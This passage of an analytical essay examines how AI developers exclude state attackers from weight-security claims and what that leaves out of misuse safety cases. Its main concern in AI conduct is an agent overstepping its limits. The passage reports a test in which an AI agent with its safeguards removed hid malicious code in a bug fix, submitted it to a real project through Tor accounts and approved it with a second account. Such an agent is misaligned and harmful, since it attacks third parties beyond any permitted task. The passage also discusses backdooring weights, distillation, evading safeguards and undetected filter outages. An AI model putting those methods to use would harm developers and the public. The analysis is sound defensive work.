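AI also can't do all of the work. OC4 teams include people who recruit informants and enter buildings. Suppose that a share of the 1,200 person-months has to be done by people and that AI speeds up everything else. The syndicate has only 40 person-months in total, so the required multiple rises quickly:

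| Share of the work that only people can do | How much AI must multiply each person's other work |
|---|---|
| None | 30 times |
| 1 per cent | About 42 times |
| 2 per cent | About 74 times |
| 3 per cent | About 290 times |
| More than 3.3 per cent | No multiple is enough |

More time helps the syndicate in a way that better AI can't. In the last row, the human part alone takes more than 40 person-months. A syndicate that took a year would have 120, and could match the state as long as people had to do less than 10 per cent of the work.

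The syndicate might be able to afford the AI labour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 per hour. Filling the gap of 1,160 person-months, at 160 hours each, would take about 186,000 hours of specialist work. If an hour of AI work were worth an hour of a specialist's, that would cost roughly $2 million, twice the OC3 budget. If it were worth four hours, the cost would fall to about $500,000. An attacker using stolen accounts wouldn't pay at all.

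No one has measured how much AI multiplies a team's output in a real operation. The activist Anthropic described clearly did the work of several people, but nobody knows whether that meant five or fifty. AISI did not measure how much its models could help a human attacker. Its doubling times describe how long a task a model can finish alone, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily double a team's output. The calculation does suggest that "collapsed" is too strong a word for the distance between OC3 and OC4, even if AI has made a large difference to small teams.

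### What a state has besides staff

States also have advantages that don't depend on how much work their hackers can do.

Access is the most important difference between state and non-state attackers. An agency may already be inside a supplier, a phone network or a data centre before it decides to attack an AI company. RAND cites a 2013 press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of hidden devices and programs in other people's systems. A criminal with excellent AI tools still has to get in, but can buy some access from other criminals, who sell logins to companies they have broken into.

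Infrastructure takes years to build, but a state can reuse it. RAND points out that one more operation therefore costs a state much less than the price of developing its tools would suggest. AI makes tools cheaper to develop, which is probably where it helps criminals most, but it doesn't give them a network of intercepted cables or a workshop for tampering with equipment.

Legal cover lets a state's staff work without fear of their own police, and they can sometimes compel local companies or employees to help. RAND's scores mostly assume that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly, and RAND warned that developers are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic companies. A criminal who offers an engineer a bribe in person risks prison, and AI doesn't reduce that risk.

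Patience depends partly on money. A crime group needs income, so it will usually abandon a difficult target for an easier one, while a state can fund a team for years without a return. AI changes this a little. The students' agents kept searching overnight and saved their progress between sessions, so waiting cost the students almost nothing. Similarly, IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC said AI-driven attacks since September 2026 had exploited no new weaknesses but had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

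These advantages make the attackers in the middle more worrying than ordinary criminals. A gang with a state's protection already has legal cover, and it may have a patron who can share access or wait for results. It lacks skilled staff, and that is the gap AI fills best. A small government has legal cover and money but few good hackers, so it would gain in the same way. If AI moves anyone from OC3 to OC4, it will probably move groups like these first, and their classification depends on which of the three tests is used.

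### Defenders have AI too

A developer can answer that its own defences are improving too. AI can look for weaknesses in a company's systems before attackers find them, check logs that no one has time to read, and respond to an intrusion within seconds. Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* describes the NCSC's proposal for a national "Cyber Shield", in which some AI agents would search for weaknesses and others would fight off attacks in real time.

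The answer is stronger for AI developers than for most companies. They can use their newest models on their own systems before criminals can get them, they know how the models work, and they can afford to run them at scale. In October 2025, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, predicted that AI would eventually leave the UK "in a far better situation", as quoted in The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*. The leading AI developers should be able to use AI for defence, and Whitehouse expected the companies that couldn't to suffer most in the meantime.

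Some of their defences also don't depend on outwitting the attacker. A physical limit on outgoing data slows skilled and unskilled intruders equally, so improvements in AI hacking do little to weaken it directly.

But once a flaw is found, engineers still have to repair it without breaking anything else, and some repairs depend on suppliers. Attackers can act as soon as they find something that works. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, judged that AI currently favours attackers and might do so for some time, despite progress in using it to secure software. Developers could be an exception, but they would need to show it with tests of their own defences.

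### What happens to a claim from 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, about 18 months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months over that period, it grew about 15-fold, or about five-fold if it doubled every eight months, as an older estimate had it. AISI doesn't treat its trend as a law, but newer models have exceeded both estimates.

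NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to Engadget, the agency advised them to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A Turkish report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, gives a more cautious version, in which they are probably out of date. A developer's threat model is a cyber-risk analysis, so the advice applies to any written in 2025 or earlier.

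The effect on a claim that nobody has updated depends on how the developer drew the line. A claim that covers crime groups by identity has become harder to keep, because it now covers stronger attackers. Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but criminals could still become able to defeat protections that stay the same.

If the line depends on technique, the claim can stay true while covering fewer attackers. In 2025, Anthropic excluded about ten groups, partly because they could build new attack chains from zero-days. More groups can probably do this now, and some may have state support. Anthropic could either exclude them too, which would lengthen its list without any change to the text, or claim to stop attackers with abilities that were once part of its reason for the exclusion.

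A claim based on attackers' resources can become outdated as AI models improve. Ten people with $1 million and a model like GPT-6.2 Astra are still an OC3 operation, but they can do much more than RAND's experts assumed in 2024. The SL3 measures are based partly on those experts' scores, so they may no longer be enough to stop an OC3 operation.

None of this shows that a crime group could steal a frontier model's weights today. But a developer that tested its defences in 2025 tested them against weaker attackers than it now faces. Until it repeats those tests with attackers who use current models, the results are weak evidence that its defences would stop crime groups in late 2026.

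## What risk does the exclusion leave without an argument?

The harm from a state stealing model weights depends on whether the state uses the model itself, whether the copy passes to others, and whether anyone notices the theft and so has a chance to prepare. A state that can reach the weights could also change them instead of copying them. Anthropic has published arguments that bear on some of these possibilities, but it wrote most of them with weaker attackers in mind.

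Anthropic repeated its exclusions in an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report, which closely follows the 2025 list of attackers, but it gave a different reason. It had previously expected tests to show that the excluded groups would gain little from a model. In the 2026 report, it wrote that stopping state attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This explains why Anthropic excludes state attackers, but not how much harm could result.

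### The state uses the model itself

Anthropic has an argument that covers a state's use of its model for biological or chemical weapons, although it doesn't present it as an argument about theft. In the February report, it considered new kinds of weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19, developed by moderately well-resourced programmes, some of which it believes exist in secret. A catastrophe would require such a programme to try to develop one of these weapons, succeed, and then release it on purpose or by accident. Anthropic thought each step was plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

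Anthropic rated the risk low mainly because Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not substantially help such a programme. This reasoning also applies to a stolen model, because theft alone doesn't give it new abilities. But a thief can train it further. Anthropic had removed some of the model's training data to make it less dangerous, and acknowledged that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly reverse the effect. Its test results may therefore understate what a state could get out of the model. The argument had also weakened by June, when Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

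Anthropic makes no comparable argument about hacking, which has no chapter in its Risk Reports. In Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*, a company spokesperson says that Fable 5 without its safeguards, which is the version a thief would have, would be "exceptionally strong at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities".

In July 2026, the UK's AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with safeguards removed and internet access switched on. According to rud.is, the models acted against real targets in ten of those runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, the agent registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and offered a software project a real bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. It then used a second account to approve the change. The agent had picked the wrong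 project, but a state could run many copies of such an agent and have its own hackers correct the errors.

A state that stole a tool for breaking encryption could use it on messages it recorded years ago. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. It isn't clear whether a thief would need the software itself or could recreate it with the weights.

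In his commentary on the August report, thezvi accepts that hacking may not be catastrophic enough on its own to count as a core threat, but argues that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with it anyway. The same could apply to surveillance and conventional weapons. Anthropic has tested how useful models are for finding and targeting opponents and for improving weapons, and it responded by adding new classifiers to its platform. A stolen copy of a model would not include those classifiers.

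Anthropic's February report also describes how automated research could disrupt the balance of power between nations. Anthropic rated this risk very low because Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report and objected that a model could speed up AI research substantially before it could fully automate it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

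METR's objection is especially relevant to theft. A state whose AI companies trail the leaders doesn't need a model that replaces every researcher, since even a modest speed-up would help it close the gap. By August, Anthropic rated the risk as low. According to rud.is, it did so with less conviction because its best tests had reached their ceiling. The model most useful for speeding up research may also be one that customers never see. Thezvi reports that the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's own researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

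Elsewhere in the February report, Anthropic lists ways it might speed up rivals with weaker safeguards, such as distillation and leaks of intellectual property, and calls them "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk. The list doesn't name theft of the weights, which would help a rival more directly.

### The copy spreads

Onward transfer happens when stolen weights pass from the first thief to others, through a leak, sale, gift or second theft. It could give the model to the same groups that developers are supposed to keep out under a bounded claim. A terrorist group that could not break into Anthropic might get the weights from someone who had.

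In February, Anthropic listed eight ways someone might get lasting help from its models with known kinds of biological or chemical weapons. In one, an attacker steals the weights and makes a version without safeguards widely available. Anthropic called this unlikely because stealing weights is difficult and the attacker would have to publish the model "without our becoming aware and taking action to shut it down".

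The argument that theft is difficult applies only to attackers whom Anthropic claims to stop. For a targeted state operation, the argument depends on noticing the published model and shutting it down. That could work if someone offered the model as a service through a company in a friendly country, but it is much less likely to work once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. After Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023, Meta sent takedown requests, but copies stayed online.

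Anthropic's scenario also requires the model to become "relatively widely available". A state could instead hand the weights privately to one allied militia, or a corrupt official could sell them to one buyer, and Anthropic would have no public copy to notice. Anthropic has published seven of its eight scenarios. Another of these covers a weapons-maker who steals the weights directly, but none covers a private transfer. Anthropic redacted the eighth scenario and part of its note on shutting down a published copy, so it may have considered private transfers and kept the details secret.

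States would usually have good reasons to keep stolen weights to themselves. Sharing them would give up an advantage, might reveal the theft, and could arm people who later turn on the state. But governments haven't always kept control of dangerous technology. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company for Pakistan's nuclear programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that reportedly came from the US National Security Agency. Within about a month, an attack that the US and UK attributed to North Korea used one of them to infect more than 200,000 computers.

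Both cases differ from weight theft. Khan's customers needed machine parts as well as designs, which slowed them down, whereas a group with stolen weights would mostly need computing power. The flaw behind the 2017 attack already had a patch when the tool became public, but a developer can't patch a stolen model. The cases show that transfer happens but not how often, because tools that stayed secret leave no public record. Stolen weights could also spread through contractors. In February 2024, internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, appeared on a public website.

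### Nobody notices

Anthropic's response to the danger of spread depends on the company becoming aware of it. It would also need to know about a theft to warn governments, or to tell software companies which flaws the model could help a thief find. The company has several tools for detecting theft, including central monitoring and limits on outgoing data.

Recent incidents show that Anthropic can miss problems for a long time. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught, according to rud.is. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and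 found no evidence of worrying misuse.

In April 2026, contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and could use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, and nobody reached the weights. The quick response is reassuring, but the two weeks before it matter more for theft, because a thief would already have taken a copy. In another case that thezvi cites, models in Anthropic's tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review.

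None of these incidents involved the systems that store the weights, which Anthropic guards more closely. But most of them were accidents, and a spy agency would try to hide its activity. rud.is also notes that the August report lists ten controls on weight security and redacts caveats on six of them without identifying the six, so outsiders can't tell how much to trust the controls that detect theft.

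Detecting no thefts is therefore only modest evidence of safety. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights in any year, and the developer would notice three such thefts in ten. The chance of at least one theft in three years is about 27 per cent. If the developer detects no theft in that time, the chance that one happened is still about 20 per cent. If it would notice nine thefts in ten, that chance would be about 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the detection rate matters. No developer appears to have published one for attackers at this level.

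### Changing the weights instead of copying them

A state might want to add a backdoor to a model that its rivals rely on. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a secret signal. For example, a coding assistant could write secure software for everyone except one defence contractor. Anthropic expects major governments and large technology companies to use its models heavily. It also offers a version on US Secret and Top Secret networks, where it said in February that it did not monitor usage.

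Limits on outgoing data do little against tampering, because an attacker can make a small change to the weights without copying terabytes out. Two-person approval and separated networks still help. A developer can also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights to detect any later change to the file, but this would not detect a backdoor introduced earlier, for instance through corrupted training data.

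Anthropic has argued at length that its models are unlikely to sabotage anyone on their own initiative, but those arguments don't address tampering by a state. Its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions and leaves out threats that involve intentional harm by people. The August Risk Report uses the term "engineered" misalignment for harmful behaviour that someone put into a model on purpose, but the eight pathways to catastrophe that thezvi lists from that report all start with a misbehaving model rather than an intruder.

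*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a scenario in which states' ability to sabotage each other's AI is useful because countries can slow AI development by threatening to interfere with their rivals' projects. This would work only if security were strong enough to keep AI from spreading to non-state groups but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other. A developer that stops criminals but not states would have roughly that level of security.

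This is a possible argument for the exclusion, though Anthropic does not appear to rely on it. Barnett and Scher do not recommend the arrangement. They rate its risk of misuse as low but its risk of war as high, and say that its stability is uncertain. Another problem is that an intruder who can get far enough into a system to damage a model may also be able to copy its weights, and a copy can spread to the non-state groups that the arrangement is supposed to exclude.

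### An example with invented numbers

The routes can be compared with a simple calculation. Let:

- *n* be the chance that an in-scope attacker, such as a crime group, steals the weights in a given year
- *s* be the chance that a state does
- *t* be the chance that a state's copy then spreads to non-state groups
- *c* be the chance of a catastrophe once non-state groups have the weights
- *u* be the chance of a catastrophe from the state's own use, beyond what it would have caused without the weights

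The risk through attackers the developer claims to stop is *n* × *c*. The risk through the excluded attackers is *s* × (*t* × *c* + *u*). Suppose, using invented numbers, that *n* is 1 per cent, *s* and *t* are both 10 per cent, *c* is 2 per cent and *u* is 0.1 per cent.

| Route | Calculation | Risk from one year's thefts |
|---|---|---|
| An in-scope attacker steals the weights | 0.01 × 0.02 | 2 in 10,000 |
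| A state steals them and its copy spreads | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 | 2 in 10,000 |
| A state steals them and causes the catastrophe itself | 0.1 × 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All routes | | 5 in 10,000 |

The excluded routes account for 60 per cent of the total risk of 5 in 10,000. A safety case that counted only in-scope attackers would put the risk at 2 in 10,000. In this example, a theft by a state has a 0.3 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, compared with 2 per cent for a theft by criminals, but the state's higher chance of success outweighs that difference. The two groups would contribute equally if a state were nearly seven times as likely to succeed as in-scope attackers.

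Changing one assumption at a time moves the result a good deal:

| Changed assumption | Excluded risk | Total risk | Excluded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 60 per cent |
| A state's copy has a 1 per cent chance of spreading | 1.2 in 10,000 | 3.2 in 10,000 | 37.5 per cent |
| A state has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights | 1.5 in 10,000 | 3.5 in 10,000 | 43 per cent |
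| The state's own use adds no risk | 2 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 50 per cent |
| In-scope attackers have a 0.5 per cent chance of stealing the weights | 3 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 75 per cent |
| A spread copy reaches many groups, and the chance of catastrophe is then 5 per cent | 6 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 | 75 per cent |

If states keep secrets better than Anthropic fears, the excluded share of the risk is still a little over a third. That share rises as a developer gets better at stopping criminals, because the risk it has removed no longer counts towards the total. If a developer has done excellent work on its bounded claim, most of the remaining risk may fall outside that claim.

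Nobody has measured any of the five inputs. A developer can learn something about *n* by hiring experts to attack its systems. RAND's scores give a rough idea of how *s* compares with *n*, but not the odds of a complete theft. The Khan and Shadow Brokers cases show only that *t* is above zero.

The chances of catastrophe are the hardest to estimate. Anthropic wrote in February that it was hard to tell from good test results how much a model would help someone carry out a project over several months. It didn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much practical laboratory experience matters, and its tests had to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Anthropic describes its risk estimates with words such as "low" and "very low". That may be wise given how little anyone knows, but it means readers can't check whether the excluded routes fit within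 the rating.

Some of the factors behind this risk may also be getting worse. rud.is lists three trends that Anthropic expects to make weight security harder: new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, models improve faster than defences, and the incentive to steal weights grows as other ways of getting a model's abilities are closed off.

### Other ways to get the same abilities

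The calculation assumes that a thief couldn't get a similar model elsewhere. If they could, the theft would add less risk.

The easiest alternative is to download an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July, AISI put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. In the opinion of a writer at rud.is, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic tested Chinese open-weight models on targeting and weapons design and found that they were behind the frontier but already showed worrying ability.

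A four-month lag would considerably shrink the extra risk from theft. Suppose the 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in the example builds up evenly over two years. If a group could download an equally good model after four months, the theft would account for only a sixth of the danger, or about 0.33 per cent. The other five sixths would remain, because the group would have the open model. Every other group that wanted the open model would have it too, including those that could never have bought or stolen the weights.

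The months before open models catch up may also be the most dangerous. Anthropic held back general release of its strongest hacking models while it helped other organisations secure important software. A state that stole one of those models then could attack software that defenders had not yet fixed. Open models may take longer to catch up with models that companies have not released, since comparisons usually use the closed models that are available to test.

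Distillation, which the US agencies warned about in September, is another route. In its August report, Anthropic counted a distillation attack as successful if it collected about 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improved the copying model at coding, hacking or biology, according to rud.is.

Anthropic's main defence is to hide part of the model's reasoning. A small model shortens and paraphrases some of the text that Claude produces between steps, which makes it less useful for training. When Anthropic trained models on the resulting transcripts, the benefit to coding and hacking fell clearly, but the results in biology were mixed. The defences applied only to Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

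A distilled model isn't a full substitute for stolen weights, though. The company making it has to collect examples through the developer's product, where filters block the most dangerous answers, so the model may learn to write software as well as Claude does and still learn little about weapons. The company also needs a reasonably strong model to start from, while a thief with the weights gets everything the developer trained.

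A state could also steal the research ideas behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to do this, and some ideas fit into a few lines of code. For the highest levels of protection, they suggest isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Stolen ideas are slower to use than stolen weights because the state must first train its own model, which requires chips, data and skilled staff. But a state that learns how to build such models can later build their successors.

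### When the other routes justify the exclusion

These alternatives make the strongest case for leaving out a state that already has good AI companies, plenty of chips and its own near-frontier models. If it can match the stolen model within months, stopping the theft would prevent little. The case is weaker for a state with skilled spies but few AI researchers. It could download only the models that others chose to publish, and it couldn't easily distil or rebuild a frontier model.

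If an open model can do as much harm as the stolen one, theft adds little risk, but catastrophic misuse may still be likely. The same reasoning would justify spending less on stopping criminals, who can download the open model too. A developer that accepts this conclusion for states but not for crime groups needs a further reason, such as the few months before open models catch up.

In its risk reporting, Anthropic distinguishes the risk its models add to what other companies already cause from the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Open-weight models are relevant to the added risk because they are part of what other companies do. They can't lower the industry-wide risk, because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, and if every developer did the same, there would be no comparable model to download. Theft would then be one of the few ways to get a frontier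 model without safeguards, and every company that held one would have excluded state-level attackers from its security claims.

In February, Anthropic said that its rating for known kinds of weapons, "very low but not negligible", held on both measures. Its argument covers individuals and small teams, and depends on them not getting the weights from a state. The availability of open models can't fill that gap in the industry-wide rating.

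The exclusion would also matter more if distillation became harder, customer checks became stricter and companies published fewer strong models, because a state that wanted an unrestricted frontier model would then have fewer alternatives to stealing one.

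## Can a claim about limited attackers support a conclusion about catastrophic misuse?

A developer that leaves state attackers out of its security claim can't use that claim alone to conclude that catastrophic misuse is unlikely, because the conclusion covers everyone who might misuse the model and the claim covers only some of the people who might steal it. Researchers have published several example safety cases for AI models, most of which either don't discuss theft by a state or assume it won't happen.

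### What the published examples do about theft

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes inability safety cases, which argue that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm, from control safety cases, which argue that safeguards stop people from using its dangerous abilities. Theft of the weights matters much more to a control case, because a thief gets past the safeguards.

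Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability case, and their paper doesn't discuss theft by states. But they want developers to state in the scope who can use the model and how, and a theft would change both. A developer that followed this advice would have to write down its assumption that the weights won't be stolen. Buhl and colleagues expect that inability cases will no longer be enough as models improve, and the assumption will then matter much more.

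*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed inability case for hacking. It argues that the model can't create unacceptable risk "even absent any safeguards", so in principle it shouldn't matter who has the weights. A tester might check whether the model helps a data analyst with no security training find flaws in a power company's software. The model passes if the analyst, using it, still does worse on hacking exercises than a junior security professional.

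Theft still matters to this case. Developers can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring for new attacks and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. That plan wouldn't work on a stolen copy. They also note that their tests could mislead, because a state might train the model on private data, such as a secret database of software flaws, and get better results than the testers did. They suggest setting the pass mark cautiously to allow for this.

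The definition of uplift used by Goemans and colleagues also leaves out what a strong state could gain. They rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state, and count uplift only when a model raises an attacker to the level of a higher tier. A state in the top tier has no higher tier to reach, so it counts as getting no uplift even if the model lets it run twice as many operations. They say future work should also count larger and more frequent attacks.

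*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the claim that AI systems won't cause a catastrophe into specific outcomes that a developer must rule out. One is that outsiders steal the weights without meaningful help from AI systems. The paper proposes that outside auditors test this by attacking the developer's security, but doesn't say how capable the auditors should be. Read literally, the claim that outsiders won't steal the weights covers every country's intelligence service, so a developer that excludes states can't make it.

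#### The example closest to a real product

The most detailed example comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. It is a control case for an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses the time they need to estimate the yearly risk:

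risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts and *D* the expected damage if one succeeds. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The assistant's uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it.

In this model, safeguards reduce risk by slowing people down. Suppose a novice needs answers to 40 questions and can use two answers a day. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 50, and many will have given up by then. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights avoids this delay.

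The 2025 example doesn't mention theft of the weights. Its last main claim is that the safeguards will stay in place, and part of the evidence is that no outsider seems "motivated and capable of removing safeguards". Clymer and colleagues rule out deliberate corruption of the training data in a similar way, because they don't think anyone who might do it would want to help novices make pathogens. Both are judgements about the motives of powerful organisations, and the example gives no further evidence for them. That is understandable in an example about testing safeguards, but a developer that reused the claim about outsiders would be ruling out the same attackers that it says in its security policy it can't stop.

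They also simulate what would happen if someone published a trick that defeated every safeguard at once. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit, and the developer has promised to respond within one month, if necessary by restricting access. If the weights leaked instead, the risk would grow in much the same way, but the developer could not restrict access to them.

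In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of arguments for models that need ASL-4 protections, which it called hypothetical examples and not official policy. According to the forum post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, the sketches rely on studying a model's internal workings, on controls that limit what it can do, and on analysing its incentives. All three deal with a model that might sabotage people on its own initiative. Anthropic expected catastrophic misuse to be one of the criteria for ASL-4, so a complete safety case would also need arguments about people who might misuse the model.

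### The missing sub-claim

With a bounded security claim, the argument that joins product safeguards to weight security becomes:

- Top claim: releasing the model does not significantly raise the chance of catastrophic misuse.
- Sub-claim 1: misuse through the product is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
- Sub-claim 2: in-scope attackers are unlikely to steal the weights.

Buhl and colleagues say that a reviewer should check whether the sub-claims together imply the top claim, and then whether the evidence supports each one. This argument fails the first check. Suppose the safeguards never fail and no criminal group ever steals the weights. A state copies them, and a corrupt official sells the copy to a terrorist group, which uses it in an attack. Both sub-claims are true, but the top claim is false. Better safeguards or better defences against criminals wouldn't help, because both already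 work perfectly in this example.

The argument needs a third sub-claim, that theft by excluded attackers would not significantly raise the chance of catastrophic misuse. To support it, a developer would have to show that a state would gain little from using the model, would not share its copy, and would not secretly alter the developer's own copy. The developer would also have to show that there is no other way to obtain the weights.

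The risk formula from the 2025 example gives an idea of how strong the evidence has to be. Let *q* be the chance that novices have a copy of the weights. The expected uplift is then:

(1 − *q*) × (uplift with safeguards) + *q* × (uplift without safeguards)

Suppose that a model without safeguards would add 100 times as much risk as the developer can accept, and that safeguards cut this to half the acceptable level. The expected added risk is then acceptable only if *q*, the probability of a leak, is below about 0.5 per cent. Perfect safeguards would raise that ceiling only to 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a developer can't make up for a real chance of a leak by improving its safeguards.

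A developer could object that the top claim is about *releasing* the model, and that release may add little to the risk of theft because a state can steal weights whether or not customers can use the model. That is mostly true, although a release may show a state what it would gain, and serving millions of customers may put copies on more machines. But the earlier decision to train the model and keep its weights also needs an argument about theft. Goemans et al. and Buhl et al. both say that safety cases could inform decisions about training as well as release.

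### Undeveloped claims and defeaters

Safety engineers have a standard way to show that part of an argument is missing. In goal structuring notation, the flow-chart format that Clymer and colleagues used in 2024, the author draws a small diamond under an "undeveloped" claim, which the argument needs but the author has not yet supported. Goemans and colleagues similarly include claims about weapons and loss of control in their chart and mark them as out of scope.

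A developer could include the third sub-claim and mark it as undeveloped. The safety case would be incomplete, but readers could see what was missing. If the developer instead lists the excluded attackers in a security policy and gives the risk rating somewhere else, readers have to find the gap themselves.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, or reason to doubt an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose a developer says its safeguards are strong because testers needed 300 hours to get past them. If a customer gets past them in an hour, that rebuts the claim. If the testers owned shares in the company and wanted the release to go ahead, that undercuts the evidence, even if the safeguards are strong.

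Theft by a state undercuts the inference from product tests to the top claim, because a thief can run the stolen model outside the product. There is a separate reason to doubt the second sub-claim if the developer tested its defences in 2025, because criminals now have much better AI tools.

Goemans and colleagues want developers to write defeaters into the safety case and say what they have done about each one. Clymer and colleagues (2024) also suggest that reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the AI system is dangerous. Someone writing a risk case would probably start with the attackers that the developer had left out.

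### Four ways to repair the argument

#### Narrow the conclusion

The simplest repair is to narrow the conclusion. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) did this for a different danger, concluding that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of "misaligned autonomous actions" that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. That conclusion clearly doesn't cover a person who uses the model to build a weapon.

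Narrowing the conclusion to match the security claim is harder for misuse, because the security claim excludes certain thieves and the conclusion is about users. A claim that leaves out state-level attackers doesn't show that the model does not significantly raise the chance of catastrophic misuse by non-state groups, because a state could steal the weights and pass them to such a group. The developer has to exclude a route to the weights as well as a type of user. For example, it could say that it doesn't expect a catastrophe from people who use its product, or who use weights stolen by an attacker the security claim covers.

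The narrower conclusion does follow from the two sub-claims, but it covers only part of the total risk, which a board or regulator needs to know to decide whether a model is safe enough.

#### Argue that the excluded thieves would do little harm

A developer could instead try to prove the third sub-claim. This is hard because it requires showing both that states would gain little from the weights and that they would keep the weights to themselves. The first depends on what a state can already do, and the second on how well it keeps secrets. Evidence for one doesn't support the other, since a state with excellent weapons scientists may also have corrupt officials who could leak the weights.

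The developer's argument also has to hold for every state that could steal the weights. It might hold for the two or three most capable states but not for a smaller one that buys its hacking tools.

#### Show that a government has accepted the risk

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires a named official to accept each risk that can't be removed, and more serious risks require more senior officials. A comparable record for model weights would include the model, the official, the estimated chance of theft and the government's planned response to a theft. No government appears to have published one. A government doesn't accept a risk just by receiving a company's report about it.

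Formal acceptance of the remaining risk would help with accountability, but it wouldn't make the original conclusion true, because it wouldn't change the chance of a catastrophe. The developer would have to change its top claim to say that a government with the authority to decide had accepted that risk. It would also have to explain why one government could accept a risk for people in other countries, since a stolen model can do harm anywhere.

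#### Compare the model with other developers' models

The last way to repair the argument is to consider marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to the risk from other models. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 policy that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Preventing one theft lowers that risk less if a state could steal a rival's model instead.

The repair changes what the developer compares its model with. Clymer and colleagues' 2025 formula measures uplift against a world without the assistant. If that world already contains similar models that anyone can misuse, the assistant's uplift shrinks, even though nobody is safer.

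The argument also fails when every company uses it. Suppose again that five developers hold equally capable models, but that a state has an independent 50 per cent chance of stealing each one. The state would steal at least one about 97 per cent of the time, or about 94 per cent if any one developer deleted its model. All five companies can therefore truthfully say that they each add only about three percentage points to the risk. Those contributions total about 16 points, so the five safety cases together leave out most of the risk.

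### The repairs at three thresholds

The repairs fail at different levels of model capability. The table applies them to three thresholds from Anthropic's policy, with the two halves of the second repair shown separately.

| Repair | Weapons help for novices | Novel weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the conclusion | Works if the conclusion excludes leaked copies | Leaves out many of the teams that the threshold describes | Leaves out the users with the most to gain |
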